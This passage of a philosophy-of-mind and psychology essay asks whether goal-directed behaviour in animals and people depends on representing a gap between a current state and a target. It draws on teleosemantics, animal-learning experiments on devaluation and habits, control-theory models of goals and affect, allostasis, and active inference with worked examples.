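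| Content | Kind | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Energy is low" | Descriptive | The animal has plenty of energy |
| "Eat" | Directive | The animal does not eat |
| "Energy is low" and "eat" | Pushmi-pullyu | In either of these cases |
| "Energy is below target" | Descriptive, about a gap | Energy is at or above the target |

Only "energy is below target" requires the animal to represent a gap. "Eat" is about what to do. "Energy is low" need not contain a comparison, even though "low" means lower than something. Suppose the signal switches on when the store falls below 40 units. That threshold is a fact about how the cells work, and the signal need not be about it, just as a smoke alarm is about fire and not the concentration of smoke that sets it off. The pushmi-pullyu reading combines "energy is low" with "eat", so it does not require the animal to represent a gap either.

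Suppose a second animal hibernates. Some of its brain cells set a target for its energy store, 60 units in summer and 90 in autumn, and the strength of its hunger signal equals the target minus the store. With 50 units stored, the signal is 10 in summer and 40 in autumn. A signal of 10 can mean that the store is at 50 or at 80, so the signal is a poor guide to the store unless one also knows the season, though it always matches the gap between the store and the target. If the animal's ancestors survived the winter because they ate in proportion to this gap, the match between signal and gap explains why their eating succeeded. Millikan's and Shea's theories then both support the content "energy is below target". Neander's theory supports it less easily, because the gap is a relation between the store and the animal's own target, not an ordinary stimulus.

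To justify that content, the signal should vary with the difference between the actual state and the target, and the animal should use it in a way that depends on that difference. There should also be a history of selection or learning in which the response succeeded because the signal matched the difference. A changing target makes this much easier to establish, though it may not be essential. If *t* never changes in Shea's machine, *r* and δ carry the same information, since anyone who knows one can calculate the other. The only reason to give them different contents is then that they play different roles in the machine.

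The target itself can still be wrong, as a thermostat's can. If the hibernating animal needed 90 units to survive the winter but its autumn target were 70, it would starve even though its signal correctly represented that there was no gap at 70.

Some theorists think that brains contain many signals that represent discrepancies. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, apply Millikan's theory to accounts in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. They argue that the error signals in these accounts represent the discrepancy between a prediction and the state of affairs it predicts. The signal then helps the internal model that receives it to reduce this discrepancy. Their argument leaves open whether brains work this way.

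### Responding to markers

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, give a reason to doubt that organisms usually detect their own deviations as such. Their example is blood clotting. Damage to an artery activates small blood cells called platelets, which help to form a clot and so prevent dangerous blood loss. Platelets have no receptor for injuries, but an injury exposes collagen, a large protein in the vessel wall. Receptors on the platelets respond to a sequence of three amino acids (glycine, proline and hydroxyproline) that repeats along the collagen.

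Hill and colleagues think that this arrangement has advantages over responding to the injury itself. Injuries vary enormously, and so does the amount of collagen they expose, whereas the short sequence is always the same and is easy for a receptor to pick up. They call it a *marker* for injury. In their definition, one thing is a marker for another, relative to an organism, a goal and an environment, if it meets four conditions:

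1. The organism's behaviour is directed towards the other thing in pursuit of the goal.
2. The marker and the other thing are not identical.
3. The marker is either a feature of the other thing or something separate that is systematically associated with it.
4. The organism could use the marker to achieve the goal.

"Organism" here includes parts of organisms, such as platelets, and groups, such as colonies. Hill and colleagues take a part's function to be what it contributes to the system's behaviour, whatever its evolutionary history, so they do not rely on selected-effect functions. They also want to describe goal-directed behaviour without assuming that the organism has a goal in any further sense.

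Hill and colleagues mainly argue that markers explain mistakes and mimicry, which they say can happen only because organisms respond to markers and not to the objects themselves. A fatty plaque in an artery can expose the same amino-acid sequence without an injury, and the resulting clot may block the artery. Parasitic chicks get food from birds of another species by singing like the birds' own young. The worm *C. elegans* finds food by smell, and some bacteria that infect it smell like the bacteria it eats. Markers can also change with experience. After an infection, some of the worms learn to avoid the smell that attracted them, although the bacteria have not changed.

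The argument works well for mimicry, because mimicry requires two different things to share whatever the organism responds to. It is weaker for mistakes in general, since a faulty platelet could become active with no marker present. The claim that organisms respond to markers is also less surprising than it sounds, because a marker can be just a feature of an object, and almost any sensor responds to some feature. It is more informative to specify which marker a system uses and how closely that marker correlates with the condition that matters.

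Platelets detect injury in the weak sense that their activity changes reliably with it. But the example doesn't require a platelet to have a state that varies with how much blood the animal has lost or how far the vessel is from being intact. The imagined animal's hunger is similar. Its brain responds to a hormone released by its fat, and if a disease stopped that release, the animal would be hungry however much energy it had stored. Stretching of the stomach, which helps to end a meal, is another marker. An agent can therefore correct a deviation reliably by responding to something that usually accompanies it.

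Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen-rich water and that contain tiny magnets. The magnets line up with the earth's magnetic field, which leads the bacteria down to sediment with little oxygen. The alignment depends on the direction of the field, not on whether the bacteria are already in the sediment, so a bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water that kills them. This mechanism seems to let the bacteria leave harmful water without any inner state that changes with the harm.

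### The frog and the fly

Dretske used the bacteria to raise a problem for theories like his own. It is unclear whether the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment or only the direction of the local magnetic field. If their function is to indicate the sediment, a bacterium that a bar magnet steers to its death has misrepresented where the sediment is, but if it is to indicate the field, the bacterium has represented the field correctly.

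The best-known version of this problem is about frogs, which snap at anything small, dark and moving. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that if flies and small, dark, moving things always went together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was just as useful as snapping at the other. Natural selection would then not settle whether the frog's visual state means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". When a frog snaps at a pellet that someone has rolled past it, that state is mistaken under the first reading but accurate under the second.

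Defenders of teleosemantics reply that selection depends on causes. Thumping always accompanied pumping in ancestral hearts, but only pumping caused those hearts to spread. This is right, but as Neander pointed out, it doesn't settle the frog's case. Responding to small, dark, moving things helped frogs catch them, which gave the frogs food, which helped them survive. Every step in this chain contributed to selection, so selection alone does not show which step the frog's signal represents.

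Each theory therefore needs its own way to choose a content. Millikan's gives the content "frog food", because snapping contributed to selection only when there was food to catch. Critics object that this leads to absurdly detailed contents, since catching a fly helped only if the fly was not infected and no crow was standing nearby. Neander's theory gives "small, dark, moving thing", because a frog's eye does not respond to nutritional value and so cannot have the function of responding to it. Her theory still allows for error, since a frog with brain damage may snap at an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

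Hill and colleagues quote a more recent formulation by Millikan, from 2024, in which a representation must be useful partly because it corresponds to what it represents. They treat the frog's black dots as markers for food, and think that several different markers could have the same content. Millikan's formulation explains why the content might be food, since a black dot with no food value would not have helped the frog. But it doesn't clearly rule out black dots as the content, because the frog's inner state also had to match small, dark, moving things to help the frog catch them.

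Further facts about frogs seem unlikely to decide between these theories, and the choice may depend on what one wants to explain. Neander argues that the contents her theory assigns suit scientific explanations of how the frog's visual system processes information, while those Millikan's theory assigns make it clearer why snapping is worthwhile. Shea expects some indeterminacy in simple systems because they have few interacting parts, and does not consider it a defect in the theory.

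For the animal whose hunger switches on at 40 units, "energy is low" and "energy is below 40" have always been true together, so its history gives little reason to prefer either. The hibernating animal's target rises every autumn, so it can have a lot of energy and still be below target. If ancestors with 80 units survived the winter because they were still hungry, that is evidence that the signal is about the gap rather than the level. Indeterminacy is therefore less of a problem for gap contents when the target has moved often enough to affect which animals survived.

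### A duplicate without a history

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning in a swamp produces, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. It walks and talks as he does, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped it. If content depends on selected-effect functions, none of Swampman's inner states are about anything. This seems wrong to many people, since Swampman would look for food when its energy ran low and would appear to know what it was looking for.

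Shea accepts part of this conclusion and argues that it is less strange than it seems. He imagines two monkeys that lightning has just created. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reliably reaches 15 degrees to the right. Shea argues that at that moment nothing makes one of them right and the other wrong. Each just tends to reach somewhere. After some time in the world, the first monkey's reaching has got it grapes, which has helped keep it alive and reinforced the habit. Getting grapes is then a task function, and the monkey's inner states begin to have content. Shea thinks this is much easier to accept than the standard view that a creature with no evolutionary history would have no contents even after a long life of learning.

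Defining functions by future benefits instead of past ones would avoid the problem, because Swampman would then have functions from the start. Shea objects that almost anything a creature does would benefit it in some circumstances, so creatures would have far too many functions. A future benefit also cannot explain why a creature behaves as it does now. Other philosophers base functions on how a living system maintains itself.

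Shea admits that his judgement about the newly created monkeys rests partly on intuition. He also argues that content helps to explain success and failure, which require a history in which some outcomes, and not others, helped to keep the behaviour going. This will not convince someone who thinks that a monkey grasping at empty air has obviously failed, even in its first minute of existence.

A swamp duplicate of the hibernating animal would have a target, a store and a signal that varied with the gap between them. From the beginning, it would eat more when the gap was larger and stop when the gap closed, even though its signal would not yet have any content on Shea's theory.

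## Action chosen for the sake of a represented outcome

A hungry rat presses a lever and gets a pellet of food. It may press because it wants the pellet and knows that pressing will bring one, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. In both cases the rat eats and its energy store recovers, so an error-control theorist could call the behaviour goal-directed. Psychologists who study animal learning use the term only when the rat acts on what it wants and knows, and they have devised experiments to test whether it does.

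Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990, and restated in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), that an animal's action calls for an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on a belief about what it causes and a desire for that result. This suggests two tests, in which the experimenter changes either the value of the outcome or whether the action causes it, then sees whether the animal's behaviour changes to match. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a 2019 review, defines an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive to both changes.

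Heyes and Dickinson use a pigeon that pecked at a small light to illustrate why watching an animal is not enough to tell whether it acts for the sake of an outcome. The light had always come before food, but the experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the bird pecked. The light no longer signalled food, and the pecking died out. Once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the light again, and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

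Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might keep believing that its approach brings food if it still gets food often enough. Chicks in a similar experiment got food about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon's behaviour rules this out, because it started pecking again after getting food by not pecking. That experience should have weakened any belief that pecking brings food.

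### Changing the value of the outcome

An *outcome devaluation* experiment has three stages. The animal learns to perform an action for a reward. The experimenter then makes the reward less attractive, without letting the animal perform the action. Finally, the animal can perform the action again but receives no reward.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first outcome devaluation experiment to use illness. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some rats then ate pellets and received injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Others had the same pellets and illness at separate times. In the final test, the rats that had come to associate the pellets with illness pressed the lever less than the others.

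The final stage must be free of rewards, because a rat that still received pellets could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without them, the rat has never experienced a press followed by a nasty pellet, so it must combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad.

Balleine and colleagues used a more complicated version with 16 thirsty rats. Each rat had to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, to get a sip of sugar water. Immediately after a single 30-minute session with this reward, eight rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. Both groups had performed each action five to seven times a minute during the session. The next day, with no rewards, the rats that had fallen ill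 right after the session performed the second action less often than the others, but the two groups did not differ on the first action.

The same rat could therefore pass the test with one action and fail it with another on the same day. The first action could still be sensitive to the reward even though it failed the test. When sugar water became available again, the rats that had fallen ill immediately soon cut back on both actions. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again before the test performed the first action less. A negative result in a devaluation test can therefore mean that the animal hasn't yet learned what the outcome is now worth.

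### Changing what the action causes

The second test, *contingency degradation*, weakens the causal link between action and outcome. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of this link:

Δ*P* = *P*(outcome | action) − *P*(outcome | no action).

If a rat gets a pellet in 5% of the seconds in which it presses and in none of the others, Δ*P* is 0.05. The experimenter can reduce Δ*P* to zero by also delivering a pellet in 5% of the seconds in which the rat does not press. Pressing is then followed by a pellet as often as before, but it no longer makes a pellet more likely.

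Balleine and Dickinson used these probabilities in *Goal-Directed Instrumental Action* (1998). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The experimenters then also delivered one of the foods free, so Δ*P* fell from 0.05 to zero for the action that earned it and stayed at 0.05 for the other. The rats reduced the first action relative to the second. Comparing two actions matters because free food also makes a rat fuller and keeps it busy eating, which could reduce both actions.

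Okasha thinks that requiring this kind of sensitivity is too strict. An animal might act on states like beliefs and desires without being able to learn how its rewards depend on its actions, since such learning seems to require reasoning of the form "if I did this, I would get that". He would count behaviour as goal-directed when it is too flexible and complex to be feasibly explained without such states, though he admits that this criterion is vaguer. Applying it also depends on how well researchers can think of other explanations, as the detours of the *Portia* spider show. Heyes and Dickinson's tests may miss some goal-directed animals, but they at least specify a result that would count against the claim.

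### Habits, in rats and people

In 1982 Christopher Adams found that devaluation reduced lever pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing, but not in rats that had earned 500. Psychologists call the second group's pressing a *habit* because the lever or the surroundings trigger it, whether or not the rat still wants the pellets. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* notes that a series of later studies replicated the effect of longer training.

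Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form because the animal stops experiencing the link between its actions and the reward, not because of the amount of training itself. A rat that is still learning presses the lever sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly, so it experiences getting more food when it presses more. A well-trained rat presses at a steady high rate and rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't, although the link between pressing and food is still there. As support, Dickinson pointed out that habits also form after limited training if the experimenter arranges for the rate of pressing to make little difference to the rate of reward.

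Long training doesn't always produce habits, even in rats. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* lists many studies in which actions stayed sensitive to devaluation, including a classic one in which rats learned two actions for two different foods.

The evidence in people is weaker still. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had practised pressing keys for snacks for three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had practised for one day cut back. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five experiments in which longer training did not produce more habits. Two other groups also failed to replicate Tricomi's result. They found that most of their participants did not cut back even after one day's practice, and suggested that the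 task creates habits so fast that further training adds little.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Participants in these experiments did not have to eat the snacks they earned. Someone who is full but keeps pressing for crisps to eat on the way home is acting for the sake of an outcome, yet the test would classify this as a habit.

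They therefore replaced the snacks with money. Students trained for one or three days to press keys for pictures of gold bars and diamonds, both of which added to their pay. A message then told them that either the gold bars or the diamonds would now reduce their pay. Longer training did not make the students less sensitive to this change. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 71 clearly adjusted their pressing, and most of the others adjusted it somewhat. The proportion who clearly adjusted was higher after three days (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), perhaps because the better-trained students understood the task better.

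The students who cut back least also tended to rate the devalued picture as less unpleasant, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern, but weaker, when they reanalysed the data from the two earlier groups. The correlations are modest, so ineffective devaluation probably accounts for only some of the apparent habits, but they are enough to undermine the claim that most people form a habit in a day.

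People may still have habits. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people switched between two sets of learned behaviours. Extra practice biased them towards the more practised set when they responded within about half a second to a second, but the bias largely disappeared when they took around three seconds. This suggests that people have habits but can override them if they have time, which the snack experiments gave them. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* presents a task designed to induce habits where earlier tasks failed. It notes that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, whereas laboratory training is short and closely spaced. The contingency test has not proved more sensitive either, as it failed to reveal habits after three days of training in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

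### An outcome without a gap

To pass both of Heyes and Dickinson's tests, a rat must represent the food, the link between its action and the food, and the food's value. It need not represent any deviation of how things are from how they should be, because it can choose by comparing the expected values of its actions. For example, pressing a lever might bring a pellet worth 10 with a probability of 0.2, and pulling a chain might bring sugar water worth 3 with a probability of 0.5. Pressing is then worth 2 on average and pulling is worth 1.5, so the rat presses. If illness lowers the pellet's value to 1, pressing is worth only 0.2 and the rat pulls the chain. The rat also pulls the chain if the pellet is still worth 10 but arrives with the same probability of 0.2 without a press, because pressing then gains it nothing.

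An error-control theorist might plausibly reply that the deviation acts earlier, by making food worth more to an animal that is short of energy, but hunger seems to affect the value of food only indirectly. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then made them less hungry. In a test without rewards, these rats pressed as much as before, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. Dickinson and Balleine (1994) conclude in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* that an animal must learn what an outcome is worth in a given state by experiencing it in that state, which they call incentive learning. A rat can therefore work for food it no longer needs if it has not yet learned that the food is worth less when it is full.

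### Starting from a mismatch

Other psychologists hold that action starts from a discrepancy. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed the *test-operate-test-exit* unit, or TOTE, as the basic unit of behaviour in place of the reflex. Someone hammering a nail tests whether its head is flush with the wood. If it sticks up, they hammer and test again, and when it is flush they stop. The hammering contains smaller TOTE units for raising the hammer and bringing it down.

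A TOTE unit is a feedback loop, but its test can be simpler than a thermostat's error signal because it may have only two results. The carpenter has to detect whether the nail sticks up, but doesn't need to measure by how much. The unit doesn't explain why the carpenter wants the nail in the wood, or why they use a hammer instead of pushing with a thumb. Devaluation and contingency degradation test those matters, so a complete account of hammering might need both theories.

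Charles Carver and Michael Scheier applied the feedback loop to human behaviour more broadly, for instance in *On the Self-Regulation of Behavior* (1998). Besides loops that reduce a difference, they include loops that increase one, as when a teenager tries to be as unlike their parents as possible.

Carver and Scheier proposed that feelings come from a second feedback loop, which monitors how fast the first is closing the gap between the current state and the goal and compares this speed with a standard. Progress faster than the standard feels good, and slower progress feels bad. Suppose a student has 80 pages of a thesis left and expects to write three a day. Writing two a day feels bad even though the gap is shrinking. Writing four feels good, and the student may ease off although nearly all the work remains. Lawrence, Carver and Scheier tested part of this in 2002 by giving people false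 feedback on a task. Everyone ended with the same score, so the size of the remaining gap could not explain why people whose scores had risen to that level were in a better mood than those whose scores had fallen to it.

### Moors's goal-directed cycle

The psychologist Agnes Moors combines a discrepancy with a choice between outcomes. Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, a paper of which Moors is a co-author, describe her theory as a repeating cycle:

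1. The agent compares a stimulus, which may be actual or anticipated, with a goal, meaning a representation of a valued outcome. If they match, the cycle stops.
2. If they differ, the agent acquires a second goal, to reduce the discrepancy. It can do this by changing or devaluing the first goal, by reinterpreting the stimulus, or by acting.
3. If it decides to act, it compares the available actions and forms an intention to perform the one with the highest expected utility. It also predicts the result.
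4. The actual result becomes the stimulus for the next cycle. If it differs from the prediction, the agent revises how much it expects from that action.

A student who wanted 10 out of 10 on a test but got 5 could settle for a lower grade, decide that the test was unfair, or study harder. Only studying harder is an attempt to get a better grade. In Moors's theory, detecting a discrepancy need not lead to any action, so the theory is less tied to overt behaviour than a thermostat model.

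Affect, the positive or negative side of experience, arises at two points in the cycle. A discrepancy between the current state and the target produces negative affect in proportion to its size and to the value of the goal, and a match produces positive affect. Having a promising action available also produces positive affect. In the simplest version that Hilpert and colleagues program, total affect is the sum of two components. The first is −*vD* while there is a gap and +*v* when there is none, where *v* is the value of the goal and *D* is the target minus the current state. The second is the expected utility of the best action, *pv*, where *p* is the probability that the action will reduce *D* to zero.

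The first simulation is a game of dice. The agent's goal is to throw a six, which counts as a score of 5, and *v* is 1. Before it can throw, its affect is −5. When it learns that it may throw, its chance of success becomes one in six and its affect rises to about −4.83. A six brings its affect to +1. In one version, every other number leaves it at −5. In another, a near miss is less negative, so a five gives −1.

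In the second simulation, the agent walks along a corridor towards a goal five steps away. Each step has a 10% chance of dropping it into a trap. If the agent knows about the trap and can tell how close it is to the goal, its chance of success rises from 0.59 at the start to 0.9 at the last step. By the formulas above, its affect rises from −4.41 to −0.1 and reaches +2 at the goal. If it falls into the trap, its affect drops to −8, because it is further from the goal than when it started and has no action left. If the agent can't perceive its progress, its affect also rises slightly as it advances, because fewer chances to fall remain.

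Hilpert and colleagues call these patterns an anticipatory "lift" and a failure "crash", and emphasise that the patterns require no separate module for anticipation. The simulations show that the theory is precise enough to simulate, but not that people feel this way, since Hilpert and colleagues didn't compare the results with human data. Such a comparison could also help to choose between theories. If the agent can see its progress but doesn't know about the trap, its affect rises steadily as it walks at a constant pace, whereas Carver and Scheier's theory would predict constant affect because the speed does not change.

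The simulations also do not test whether a discrepancy starts an action. In every state the agent had at most one action available, so it never had to choose, and its affect had no influence on what it did. The formula for choosing an action, *pv*, does not include the size of the gap either. The probability of reducing *D* to zero is the probability of reaching the goal, so an agent that represented only outcomes would rank its options the same way. For a single choice, partial success adds nothing to an action's expected utility. If the student with 5 out of 10 could be certain of getting 9 by studying but had no chance of a 10, studying would have an expected utility of zero. In this version of the theory, the discrepancy determines whether the agent looks for an action and how it feels, and the represented outcome determines which action it chooses.

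### Setting harder goals

In *Negative Self-Efficacy and Goal Effects Revisited* (2003), Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke object to control theories that treat all behaviour as an attempt to close gaps between a goal and the current state. They argue that people first create these gaps by adopting challenging goals and then work to reduce them. A runner who meets her goal of finishing 10 kilometres in 50 minutes has no gap left to close, yet many runners in her place start training for 48 minutes. If people only wanted to be free of gaps, they could more easily choose goals they had already met.

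Control theorists such as Jeffrey Vancouver reply that a higher loop sets the new target, as Powers proposed. The runner may want to be among the best in her club. A time of 50 minutes leaves her short of that, so the higher loop lowers the target time to 48. Lowering the target creates a gap, but it is part of closing a larger one. Scherbaum and Vancouver (2010), in *If We Produce Discrepancies, Then How?*, built a computational model from negative feedback loops to show that such a system can raise its own goals.

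Bandura and Locke cite a large body of research on goal setting and nine meta-analyses in which people with more *self-efficacy*, or confidence in their ability to do a task, performed better. In a 2002 review of goal-setting research, Locke and Gary Latham reported that people with specific, difficult goals outperformed people who were told to do their best by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. Vancouver and colleagues cite experiments with the code-breaking game Mastermind. More confident players did better overall, but when a player's confidence rose from one game to the next, their performance tended to get worse. Vancouver attributes this to confident players overestimating how close they are to the solution and so taking less care.

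Neither set of findings establishes where goals come from. Under both accounts, a difficult goal should improve performance, because raising the reference value of a feedback loop increases the error that drives it. The Mastermind results concern how hard people work towards a goal they already have.

In an earlier experiment that bears more directly on the role of discrepancies, Bandura and Daniel Cervone (1983) had 90 students do strenuous exercise with a goal, with feedback on their performance, with both, or with neither. Only the combination of a goal and feedback had a strong effect on effort. Among students who had both, those who were most dissatisfied with falling short and most confident of reaching the goal increased their effort most. This fits the idea that people have to compare their performance with a standard before a goal affects how hard they try, at least in this kind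 of task. Bandura and Locke can accept this, because they also think people work to reduce discrepancies once they have adopted a goal.

The control theorists' reply is coherent, but it is too easy to invent a higher target after the fact for any goal that someone adopts. The reply explains a goal only if there is independent evidence of the higher target. Powers's test for the controlled quantity suggests a way to look for that evidence. If the runner wants a faster time in order to be among the best in her club, she should stop lowering her target when several faster members leave. If she keeps lowering it, her target must serve some other purpose, or none. Control theorists must also explain where the highest targets come from, since no further loop can set them. The inborn targets that Powers and colleagues proposed were for physiological states, and it would take much more explanation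 to get from those to a target time for 10 kilometres.

The runner's new two-minute gap arose because her target changed, as the set point does in a fever. Unlike a feverish animal, she had to think of a time she had never run.

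## Goals as expected states and action on forecast deviations

The body also changes its targets, sometimes before any deviation has occurred. The physiologist Walter Cannon reported in 1920 that members of the Harvard football team, waiting for a game, had so much glucose in their blood that some spilled into their urine. The neuroscientist Peter Sterling treats this as a response to a prediction, since the players were about to need the energy, whereas measured against a fixed set point it would be a large error.

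Sterling and Joseph Eyer coined the word *allostasis*, "stability through change", in 1988 for regulation that works by predicting needs. In the first chapter of *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation* (Schulkin, 2004), Sterling contrasts it with *homeostasis*, which he describes as holding each variable at a set point by sensing and correcting errors. He accepts that the body has many such feedback loops, but thinks the brain overrides them when it expects the body to need a different level.

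Sterling's main example is a record of one man's blood pressure, plotted every five minutes for 24 hours. The pressure hovered around 110/70 for two hours, fell to 80/50 when he dozed in a lecture, and jumped to 150/70 when somebody jabbed him with a pin. It reached 170/90 during sex and sank to about 70/40 in sleep. Sterling argues that a system that held pressure at 110/70 would not spend as much time far below that value as above it, and that a badly tuned system would lag or oscillate. He concludes that the brain matches the pressure to the demand it anticipates, and that 110/70 is what the most frequent demand requires.

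The record is good evidence against a fixed set point but weaker evidence for prediction. The jump to 150/70 came after the jab, and a set point that shifted with the man's activity could produce much the same curve. Sterling's diagram of allostasis keeps the set point, the sensor and the comparison, and adds a prediction based on prior knowledge. He therefore disagrees with the homeostatic model largely about what changes the set point and when.

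Insulin is a clearer case of acting early. The sight, smell and taste of a meal make the pancreas release insulin before the meal's sugar reaches the blood, which can prevent a large rise in blood sugar. Experiments on thirst and hunger have found similar anticipation. But early insulin release does not require a forecast of blood sugar. The smell of food signals a coming rise, and an inherited or learned response to the smell would be enough.

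Sterling argues that prediction is better than correction because it is more efficient. Skeletal muscle uses about 1.2 litres of blood a minute at rest and 22 at peak effort. The heart cannot supply all of the increase, so about a tenth of the muscles' peak flow is diverted from other organs, mainly the kidneys and gut. Sharing blood takes fewer resources than giving every organ its own reserve, but the body has to track all the organs and predict which will need blood next. In *Allostasis* (2012), Sterling extends the argument to behaviour, where an animal saves energy by moving somewhere warmer before its body cools. He also lists remembering errors, so as to make fewer of them, among the advantages of allostasis, so past deviations still inform predictions in his theory.

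A system that moves its own target must also move it in time. Nguy (2026), in *Allostatic Control Systems*, simulated a controller that moved its target only after enough outcomes of its earlier decisions were available. Its decisions cost 1.51% more than those of a matched controller that used the latest outcomes without waiting, because the environment had often changed again before a correction took effect. Neither controller made forecasts, so the result is not evidence against Sterling, but it illustrates the delay that a good forecast could avoid.

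### From surprise to action

Active inference, a theory developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, expresses the idea of acting on predictions mathematically. It starts from the premise that an organism survives only while it stays within the states typical of its kind. For a living human, a body temperature of 30 °C is improbable as well as dangerous. The *surprisal* of an observation is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the organism's model assigns to it. "Model" is meant very broadly here and can include the shape of the body. An observation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61.

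According to the *free energy principle*, organisms persist by keeping surprisal low. Krupnik (2025) explains in *Born to act* that surprisal is usually too hard to compute, so in the theory, organisms minimise *variational free energy* instead. It is never smaller than surprisal, so lowering it lowers the upper limit on surprisal.

An organism can reduce a mismatch between prediction and sensation through perception, which revises the prediction, or through action, which changes the sensation. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, give the example of an organism that feels warmer than it predicted. It can revise its prediction, inferring that the day is hot, or move into the shade until it feels as it predicted.

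Active inference explains even simple movements in this way. To raise a leg, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised leg. The prediction is false at first, and the leg moves until it comes true. Krupnik points out that the brain must turn down the sensations from the leg's current position, or the prediction would change to match them instead. For example, the brain might predict that the foot is 40 cm off the floor while sensory signals indicate zero. If it gave both signals the same weight, or *precision*, it would estimate 20 cm, and half of the mismatch would vanish without any movement. If it gave the prediction nine times the weight, it would estimate 36 cm, and most of the mismatch would remain for the muscles to remove.

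At this level the theory is close to Powers's. The predicted sensation acts as a reference and the mismatch as an error signal. The deviation exists in the present, though the prediction created it, much as a raised set point creates a deviation in a fever.

Longer-term goals enter as *priors*, probabilities that the agent assigns before the evidence comes in. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* derives them from the value of each outcome with a softmax function:

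*P*(*o*) = *e*^(β*r*(*o*)) / Σ *e*^(β*r*)

Here *r* is the value of an outcome (on some theories, how far it reduces a bodily need), the sum runs over all outcomes, and β sets how strongly differences in value affect the probabilities. This formalism treats wanting an outcome as expecting it. If being fed is worth 2.2 units more than being hungry, and β is 1, the agent expects to be fed with probability 0.9 and hungry with probability 0.1.

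### Scoring a plan before carrying it out

A plan concerns sensations that the agent has not yet had, so the agent scores it by its *expected free energy*, *G*. *Revealing human sensitivity to a latent temporal structure of changes* and *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) both break *G* down into risk and ambiguity. Written out for a plan π, these are

*G*(π) = Σ *Q*(*o*|π) ln [*Q*(*o*|π) / *P*(*o*)] + Σ *Q*(*s*|π) *H*(*o*|*s*).

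*Q*(*o*|π) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome *o* if it follows plan π, and *P*(*o*) is the preferred probability of that outcome. The first sum is the *risk*, which measures how far the predicted outcomes diverge from the preferred ones and is zero only if they match exactly. The second sum is the *ambiguity*, which measures how uncertain the agent's observations would be in each hidden state *s*, averaged over the states the plan may lead to. A fuel gauge that might show any reading, however much fuel is in the tank, is highly ambiguous. Some versions of *G* also subtract a term for *novelty*, which favours plans that would help the agent learn how its world works.

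Suppose an animal's preferred outcomes are fed with a probability of 0.9 and hungry with a probability of 0.1. It predicts 0.8 and 0.2 if it searches for food, and 0.3 and 0.7 if it rests. The risks are

searching: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.094 + 0.139 ≈ 0.04

resting: 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) = −0.330 + 1.362 ≈ 1.03

Agents in these models typically choose each plan with a probability proportional to *e*^(−*G*), as *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) explains. Without ambiguity, this animal searches about 73% of the time and rests about 27%.

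The animal may have just eaten, so its energy store could be exactly on target and an ordinary error signal would be zero. The 1.03 is the deviation between the probabilities of what would happen if the animal rested and the probabilities that represent what it prefers. The animal calculates this although no actual deviation has occurred, and if it finds food, it avoids the hunger it forecast. Active inference therefore needs a target and a comparison, but the agent can act without a deviation having happened first.

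Oddly, a plan that was certain to feed the animal would have a higher risk than searching, at ln(1/0.9), or 0.11, compared with 0.04. Taken literally, the preferences mean that the animal prefers to be hungry a tenth of the time. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives an equivalent formula that helps explain this. *G* is also the average surprisal of the predicted outcomes, measured against the preferences, minus the information that the agent expects to gain. With no ambiguity, searching scores 0.54 − 0.50 and the certain meal scores 0.11 − 0. The certain meal does much better on preferences alone and loses only because the animal would learn nothing from it. Sharper preferences reverse the result. If the animal prefers to be fed with a probability of 0.999, the certain meal scores 0.001 and searching 0.88.

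When the preferences in this second formula come from a softmax function, the average surprisal is a constant minus β times the plan's expected value. Information aside, the animal therefore ranks its plans just as a rat would if it compared the expected values of two actions without representing a gap. Their choices differ only where information matters.

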